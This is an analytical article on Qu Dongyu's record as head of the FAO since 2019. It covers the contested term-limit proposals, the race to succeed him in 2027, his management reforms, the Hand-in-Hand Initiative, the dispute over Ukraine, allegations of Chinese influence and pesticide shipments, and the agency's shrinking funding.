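Published accounts of the plan disagree. Decode39's *Beijing's FAO chief pushes for more power and money* correctly described it as a six-year term followed by a four-year term, and mentioned speculation that Qu might seek an amendment to extend his tenure to ten years. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune described five-year terms and stated as fact that the change would be retroactive, keeping Qu in office through 2029.

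The mistake about five-year terms is easy to understand. A one-page English summary by FAO's Legal Counsel mentions a ten-year maximum, in line with other leading UN organizations, but not how to divide it. Readers who knew the UN system would naturally assume two five-year terms. Under either account, ten years from August 2019 would end in the summer of 2029, the date that mattered politically.

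There is less evidence for the claim about Qu. The lawyers' section on the term of office neither proposes applying the change to him nor rules it out. One sentence excluding the current Director-General would have removed most of the suspicion. On 6 December 2024, the last day of the Council meeting, Qu told members in *CL176 Closing Remarks* (Qu, 2024) that "32 months remain", which runs to the existing end of his term in late July 2027. He may have hoped for a longer term and realised during the week that he wouldn't get it, but he does not ask for one in any published text.

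The Council did not receive the package well. Nugraha (2025), in *Envisioning FAO reform, addressing planetary crisis*, writes that only Indonesia, India and several like-minded countries welcomed it. Nugraha, an Indonesian diplomat on FAO's legal committee, thought the other members were prejudiced against the proposals, so he had no reason to exaggerate the opposition. He defends the larger Council and the new preamble at some length but doesn't mention the longer term.

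Under the Legal Counsel's timetable, the Council's committees would study the proposals in spring 2025, the Council would return to them in April and the Conference would decide in June. Changing the constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the Conference, more than the 57% Qu won in 2019. In April he thanked members for their work on an "agreed roadmap" based on his proposals, in *177th Session of the FAO Council Closing Remarks* (Qu, 2025). The Council's agenda that December included a "diagnostic exercise" on potential reforms, according to FAO's *Council* (2025). The members had evidently chosen a slower review over quick approval. The 2009 limits still apply, as the Government of Ireland noted when it nominated a candidate for the next election.

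### The race to succeed him

Qu must therefore leave on 31 July 2027, and the Conference will choose his successor in late June or early July of that year. His power over senior appointments should weaken before then. FAO's legal committee endorsed a rule that anyone a Director-General appoints at director level or above in the last six months of a mandate must leave within five months of the mandate's end. For Qu, those six months start in February 2027.

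Three EU governments have put forward candidates. Italy announced its support for Maurizio Martina in February 2026, according to Eunews (2026). Martina is a former agriculture minister who has been one of Qu's deputies at FAO since 2021. Ireland chose Phil Hogan, a former European commissioner for agriculture and trade, and Spain chose its agriculture minister, Luis Planas. Martina knows the agency best, though he may have to answer for decisions made under Qu.

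Having three candidates is awkward for a group that wants to end a 50-year wait for the post. Agence Europe's *Paris backs Ireland's Phil Hogan to head FAO* reported in March 2026 that France supported Hogan. Planas hoped ministers would agree on one name at a meeting in Cyprus in early May, according to Agence Europe's *Luis Planas hopes for swift agreement on European candidacy for post*. RTÉ reported that all three were still in the race that month and that officials were aiming for a decision by July at the latest.

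FAO's rules don't require them to choose, and all three could stand, as Irish Farmers Journal's *Hogan in the race to lead the FAO* points out. Nominations close in late February 2027, so a three-month window would open around the start of December 2026 and other regions still have time to enter. There was no sign of a candidate from Asia when the article appeared in 2026. The article also warned that Hogan would have to overcome resentment in Brussels over Ireland's vote against the EU's trade deal with Mercosur, the South American bloc.

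Agreement within the EU would secure only a small part of the vote. *EU Heads of Missions meeting*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number of voting members at 193, while the Irish government puts it at 194. If all of them vote, the winner will need 97 or 98 votes. The EU has 27, so any European candidate will need at least 70 from outside the EU. In 2019 Geslain-Lanéelle got between 43 and 71 such votes. The Council of the EU (2025) had already advised member states to seek support from other regions if they wanted the post.

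## His record as Director-General since 2019

Qu has largely reorganised FAO, and his successor will take over in 2027. The agency spends much more on projects than it did when he arrived, and works more closely with companies and development banks. Western governments have accepted most of these changes, but have complained about his silence on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and about Chinese influence at FAO.

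### The new management structure

Qu began reorganising FAO in late 2019 by creating headquarters units for innovation, for biodiversity, and for small island states and the poorest and landlocked countries. In June 2020 the Council approved a much bigger change to FAO's structure, which had consisted of departments and separate teams running the programmes that cut across them. Qu replaced these with offices for agency-wide subjects such as climate change, divisions for technical fields such as fisheries, and three centres that work with other UN bodies and development banks. He abolished the assistant directors-general as a layer of management, although a few directors later got the title back. The deputy directors-general, chief economist, chief scientist and chief of staff now form a single leadership team that covers every subject.

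With fewer layers of management, a director should get decisions faster, but fewer senior managers control enough of the organisation to resist the Director-General. In *The United Nations and China's Rise*, published by the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe after the 2023 election, the researcher Max-Otto Baumann calls the reform overdue but says it arguably strengthened Qu's position.

MOPAN (2024), a network of mostly Western governments that assesses international agencies, found that FAO's staff were satisfied with the new reporting lines and that successive staff surveys showed progress. China is not a member of the network, and American and Canadian diplomats championed the assessment, so it is unlikely to be biased in Qu's favour.

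The reform did much less for the country offices, which matter most to farmers. FAO had over 3,800 projects at the end of 2023 and ran 84% of them at country level. That year its management admitted it had not given these offices the staff and systems they needed. Member governments share the blame, because they then insisted that any solution cost nothing extra and take no money from headquarters.

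Recruitment also became slower. Three inspectors from the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews UN agencies, found that more than a fifth of posts were vacant and that choosing someone took an average of 178 days after a job was advertised (Fernández Opazo, Chernikov and Hunte, 2023, *Review of management and administration in the Food and Agriculture Organization*). They attributed part of the delay to Qu's managers setting up a separate panel for each vacancy instead of keeping lists of pre-approved candidates, as they had before. The slower process may be fairer.

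The inspectors planned their review for 2021. Qu agreed to it, then asked them to wait until 2024, after the next election. According to The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN*, FAO argued that the review was meant to give an independent view of the start of the reforms, and that the pandemic had delayed it too long to do so. The inspectors suspended their work and reported the matter to the UN General Assembly, and the Council told FAO to state in writing that it was willing to be reviewed. The eventual report is mostly about vacancies, budgets and risk management, and would hardly have stopped Qu being re-elected. But it identifies a real weakness in oversight, since the heads of the ethics and ombudsman offices depended on management to renew their contracts and the Inspector General reported only to Qu.

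### The Four Betters and the donors' money

The Strategic Framework 2022–31, FAO's ten-year plan, replaced the five objectives of its predecessor with the Four Betters as long-term aims. Below them are 20 programme areas: five for better production, five for better nutrition, three for a better environment and seven for a better life. "Digital agriculture", for example, comes under better production. Managers are supposed to plan their projects around these areas and report results against a stated outcome for each.

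The plan's twenty areas cover nearly everything FAO might want to do, so they give little guidance on what it should stop doing. Donors influence FAO's work more than the plan does. Between 2019 and 2023 FAO's spending from voluntary contributions rose from $0.91 billion to $1.57 billion a year, while its core budget, which members must pay, stayed at $502.8 million. Donors had tied 95% of the voluntary money to particular purposes. MOPAN warned that this could spread FAO's work over too many fields and leave some of its priorities short of funds.

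Qu deserves some credit for the growth, because part of it came from partners he set out to attract. Contributions from international financial institutions rose from $3 million in 2019 to $231 million in 2023, and those from specialised funds, mainly for climate and the environment, more than doubled to $331 million. The food crisis of 2022 also made donors more generous. US contributions alone rose from $158 million in 2020 to $449 million in 2022, according to Baumann.

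It is harder to tell what the money achieved. FAO's *Programme Evaluation Report 2025* (2025) summarises 108 evaluations from 2023–24, covering 76 countries and about $4.6 billion of programmes, but the findings on a fisheries project in one country and a forestry project in another can't easily be combined. MOPAN found that FAO still lacked a system for showing how much its work contributed to the results it reported, and that it needed to think harder about whether benefits would last.

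### Hand-in-Hand and the World Food Forum

Qu's flagship programme is the Hand-in-Hand Initiative, which tries to bring investors to poor farming regions. An online mapping platform first combines data on living conditions, land and climate to find places where farming could produce much more than it does. The country's government then draws up an investment programme. According to FAO, the government presents this programme to development banks, foundations and companies at a forum in Rome each October, and meets interested investors one to one. For example, if the maps showed a valley with good soil, many poor households and no cold storage, the government might look for someone to build a cold store.

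FAO acts as a broker in the initiative, which lets a small core budget go further. But private investors want a return, and the poorest places may not offer one. In December 2025 Qu called the initiative "our living proof" of FAO's partnership model, according to FAO. Proof would require evidence beyond pledges and meetings that investors put in money they would otherwise have spent elsewhere, and that poor farmers earned more as a result.

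The mapping platform also led to a dispute about data. In 2021 an EU delegate objected that the initiative's Data Lab was monitoring "social unrest", which the EU considered outside FAO's mandate. European governments wanted members to oversee the data work and set rules on privacy and property rights. FAO's management replied that it already followed UN protocols and saw no need for an intergovernmental body.

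In February 2020 Qu signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on FAO's behalf, alongside the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and the Italian government. It sets out six principles for those who build and use AI to follow: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. Qu has since talked mostly about inclusion. According to FAO, he told Asia-Pacific ministers in Hangzhou in August 2026 that AI must not widen the digital, rural and gender divides. He said "We can make use of AI, but we cannot eat AI," and suggested using it for weather forecasts, early warnings of pests, irrigation and matching supply with demand.

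The World Food Forum began as a youth event and became FAO's main annual gathering, which includes the Hand-in-Hand investors' meeting. FAO's *World Food Forum 2026 closes with renewed commitment to end hunger* (2026) reports a record global audience. The forum has brought FAO attention, but it has hurt the Committee on World Food Security, where governments and civil society groups draw up guidelines together. Qu moved the committee's annual meeting from its traditional date around World Food Day, when the forum now takes place. Baumann reports that civil society groups fear losing influence to companies and powerful states. He also finds that the right to food and agroecology, which applies ecological and social principles to farming, have faded from FAO's agenda under Qu.

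### The dispute over Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine were both major grain exporters when Russia invaded in February 2022, so the war clearly fell within FAO's remit. In the title of its first note on what the war meant for food markets, FAO used the phrase "the current conflict", which it had changed to "the war in Ukraine" by June. Despite explicit Western pressure, Qu himself would not call it a war of aggression or a breach of the UN Charter, or blame it for higher food prices. According to Decode39, Foreign Policy complained in April 2022 that nobody listening to him would know Russia was bombing Ukrainian farms and blockading grain exports.

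Western members called a special meeting of the Council despite China's opposition. In a decision sponsored by 80 countries, the Council condemned Russia's aggression, said it was driving food insecurity, and asked FAO to monitor the effects closely. China accused the Western members of politicising FAO's work and urged the agency to keep its "neutrality as a technical platform". Qu took the same position on neutrality.

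This caution had some justification, because FAO needs data from Russia as well as Ukraine, and many of its members did not want to take sides. However, the UN General Assembly had already condemned the invasion by 141 votes in March, so Qu could have quoted the UN's position without inventing one. He could also have described the blockade of grain ports as a matter of food supply, without discussing who was right.

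Citing leaked documents, The Diplomat reports that FAO's management blocked an analysis that could have hurt China's interests as China tried to buy maize before an expected price rise. If the report is true, FAO withheld market information that other importers needed, which is much worse than choosing bland words. The article does not identify the documents, so outsiders can't check them.

FAO worked in Ukraine throughout, giving farmers seed and cash and supplying plastic sleeves and loading machinery to store grain they couldn't export. Japan and Canada paid for much of the storage. The political dispute continued anyway. The Council of the European Union's *Main outcomes of 44th Session of the FAO Conference* (2025) refers to a 2023 decision to suspend Russia from the FAO Council, and counts keeping to that position in 2025 as a success.

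Qu's language about a later crisis suggests that his caution is partly habit. Opening the Council in June 2026, he called the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which carries 20–30% of the world's fertiliser exports, a "sudden-onset geopolitical shock" and did not say who was responsible, according to FAO. But he was specific about the consequences, warning of a fertiliser shortage rather than an immediate food shortage. FAO's standing had improved since 2022, when the UN Secretary-General gave the food work of his crisis group to the head of the UN's environment agency. In 2026, by Qu's account, the Secretary-General asked him to chair the food security group of his Middle East task force.

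### Does FAO serve Beijing?

The main investigation is a documentary by four German public broadcasters, shown two days before Qu's re-election in 2023. DW's *China. Power. Food* (2024) has almost the same title and findings and is probably an English version of the same research, so it should not count as independent confirmation. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "totally unacceptable" and said Qu's large majority showed how highly the world valued his work. He had no opponent, so the majority is of little help in judging the evidence.

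According to DW, Chinese nationals held two director posts before Qu's election and six afterwards. Whether six is a lot depends on the comparison. China is the second-largest payer of compulsory contributions, after the United States, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, and its share under the UN scale for 2024–25 was about 15%. FAO's *Diagnostic exercise with regard to potential reforms* (2025) lists 61 senior managers, including deputies, regional coordinators and heads of liaison offices. Six would be 10% of them, which is less than China's share of compulsory contributions, but 22% of the 27 who are ordinary directors. China's share of FAO's total income is much smaller than 15%, because most of that income is voluntary contributions, which come mainly from rich Western countries.

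Baumann finds Chinese nationals over-represented in the jobs closest to Qu's priorities. One of the six Chinese directors is in charge of crop protection, which includes pesticides, and Chinese officials also hold senior posts dealing with data.

DW also reports on officers whom China pays to work at FAO. Other countries fund staff this way too, but Chinese tender documents require the officers to have the right "political ideology" and to report regularly to the Chinese embassy in Rome. This is the best evidence in the film, because it comes from China's own documents and international civil servants are not supposed to answer to their governments. It shows what China expects of the officers, but not that Qu himself takes orders. Baumann writes that diplomats think it rather likely that Qu coordinates closely with the embassy, but less clear how far this goes beyond bad practice elsewhere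 in the UN.

There is less evidence about the Belt and Road Initiative, which Qu had already promoted as vice-minister. Baumann links individual Hand-in-Hand projects in Panama, Laos and São Tomé and Príncipe fairly directly to China's interests, but says FAO publishes too little to show whether China gains more from Hand-in-Hand than other countries do. An American deputy director-general ran the department responsible for Hand-in-Hand, so it is less likely to be a purely Chinese scheme.

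In 2020 FAO signed an agreement with Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company owned by the Chinese state firm ChemChina, for "technical exchanges and consultation". Qu also signed a letter of intent with CropLife International, the pesticide industry's main lobby group. FAO's stated policy is to use pesticides only as a last resort. Allan Hruska, a former FAO crop protection officer, said that after the CropLife deal FAO was "no longer an honest, neutral broker", according to the US government broadcaster VOA. This is a good objection, but it concerns the pesticide industry more than China, since CropLife's members also include Bayer of Germany and Sumitomo of Japan.

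The German reporters found that Syngenta was by far the largest supplier in FAO's data on pesticide deliveries. They also found from internal documents that FAO had approved dozens of shipments of problematic pesticides to Asia and Africa since 2020, many with ingredients the EU no longer allows. Some were insecticides for emergencies such as the locust plague then destroying crops in East Africa. Others were weedkillers and fungicides, which aren't used against locusts.

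FAO replied that it does not supply "highly hazardous" pesticides and sends only products the receiving country has approved. That could be true even if the reporters are right, because the EU bans some substances outside FAO's category. But a poor country may approve a product without being able to test it properly or train farmers to use it safely, and FAO would not answer questions about particular shipments. Hans Dreyer, another former FAO employee, was shocked by how often FAO had approved them. The published figures include no comparable count from before Qu's time, so they can't show how much he changed. Syngenta's position at the top is also weak evidence of favouritism, because the company is one of the world's biggest pesticide makers.

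Overall, Baumann considers Qu an energetic reformer who has won respect even from his critics, and finds Chinese control of FAO "ultimately difficult to prove". The Diplomat also credits Qu with a good start and a serious management reform before the disputes of 2022. Both point out that Western states pursue their own interests in the UN as well. This seems fair, but Qu could have made the question of Chinese control easier to settle by having FAO publish more about its data, its pesticide approvals and its Hand-in-Hand projects.

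### Less money and a "Renaissance"

Since 2025 Qu has had to run FAO with fewer resources. Management proposed a core budget of $1,021.7 million for 2026–27, about the same in dollars as for the previous two years. To stay within it, FAO planned net cuts of $26.4 million and the loss of 177 posts. The EU puts the final reduction at $24 million and says it protected funding for statistics, food standards and work on animal and plant diseases.

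According to FAO, Qu told the Council at its opening on 30 November 2026 that the organization had been through a "silent revolution" and that its Renaissance was "a concrete and visible reality". He credited five priorities: raising money (which he called "Vitamin M"), digital innovation, the World Food Forum, stronger country offices and investment in staff.

Three weeks earlier he had told members that FAO had raised more than $1.1 billion by late October, about as much as a year before, according to FAO's *Director-General calls for predictable financing, stronger technical capacity and greater efficiency*. That is a respectable result when governments are cutting aid, but at the same pace FAO would end the year with around $1.3 billion, compared with $2.0 billion in voluntary contributions in 2023. Large agreements sometimes come in late, and FAO may not count the two totals in the same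 way, but the funding boom of his first term appears to be over.

Funding for emergency aid is in much worse shape. In December 2025 FAO launched its first global emergency appeal, asking for $2.5 billion to help more than 100 million people in 54 countries. It had received 8% of that by the end of May and 13.4%, or about $335 million, by mid-October. That is a little over $3 per person, compared with the roughly $25 it asked for. FAO aims to help 80 million people in 2027.

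Qu also said $616 million in grants from FAO's Technical Cooperation Programme had "helped mobilize" nearly $10 billion over eight years, about 16 times as much. Donors might have funded many of the resulting projects anyway, and the eight years must include some of his predecessor's time. Other figures better show what FAO does for people. Its farmer field schools, where farmers learn by experimenting together on a plot, have reached more than 455,000 producers in 86 countries. It has also carried out 80 projects in 36 countries to protect farmers before an expected drought, flood or other shock.

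The claims about staff and country offices are the least convincing. FAO's workforce grew by 2,938 between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, but staff made up only 160 of that increase. The rest were consultants, contractors and project workers, whom FAO can let go when a project ends. The plan to cut 177 core posts came later.

Qu also called the changes "irreversible", although members were still deciding what they wanted to change. Their review began after FAO published proposals for its 80th anniversary, and the Conference put members in charge of it in 2025. FAO's evaluation office first gathered more than 300 recommendations from earlier assessments and 168 improvements that had been promised after internal audits but were still unfinished in September 2025. It had only four months, in which it interviewed 100 managers but had little time to consult ordinary staff. Food Tank's *The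 Global Food System Is Broken* (2025) called for a wider review, because FAO's evaluations rarely ask whether its work overlaps with that of other UN agencies.

Working groups of member governments were due to give the Council their final recommendations in December 2026, the same week as Qu's speech. The process runs until the 2027 Conference.
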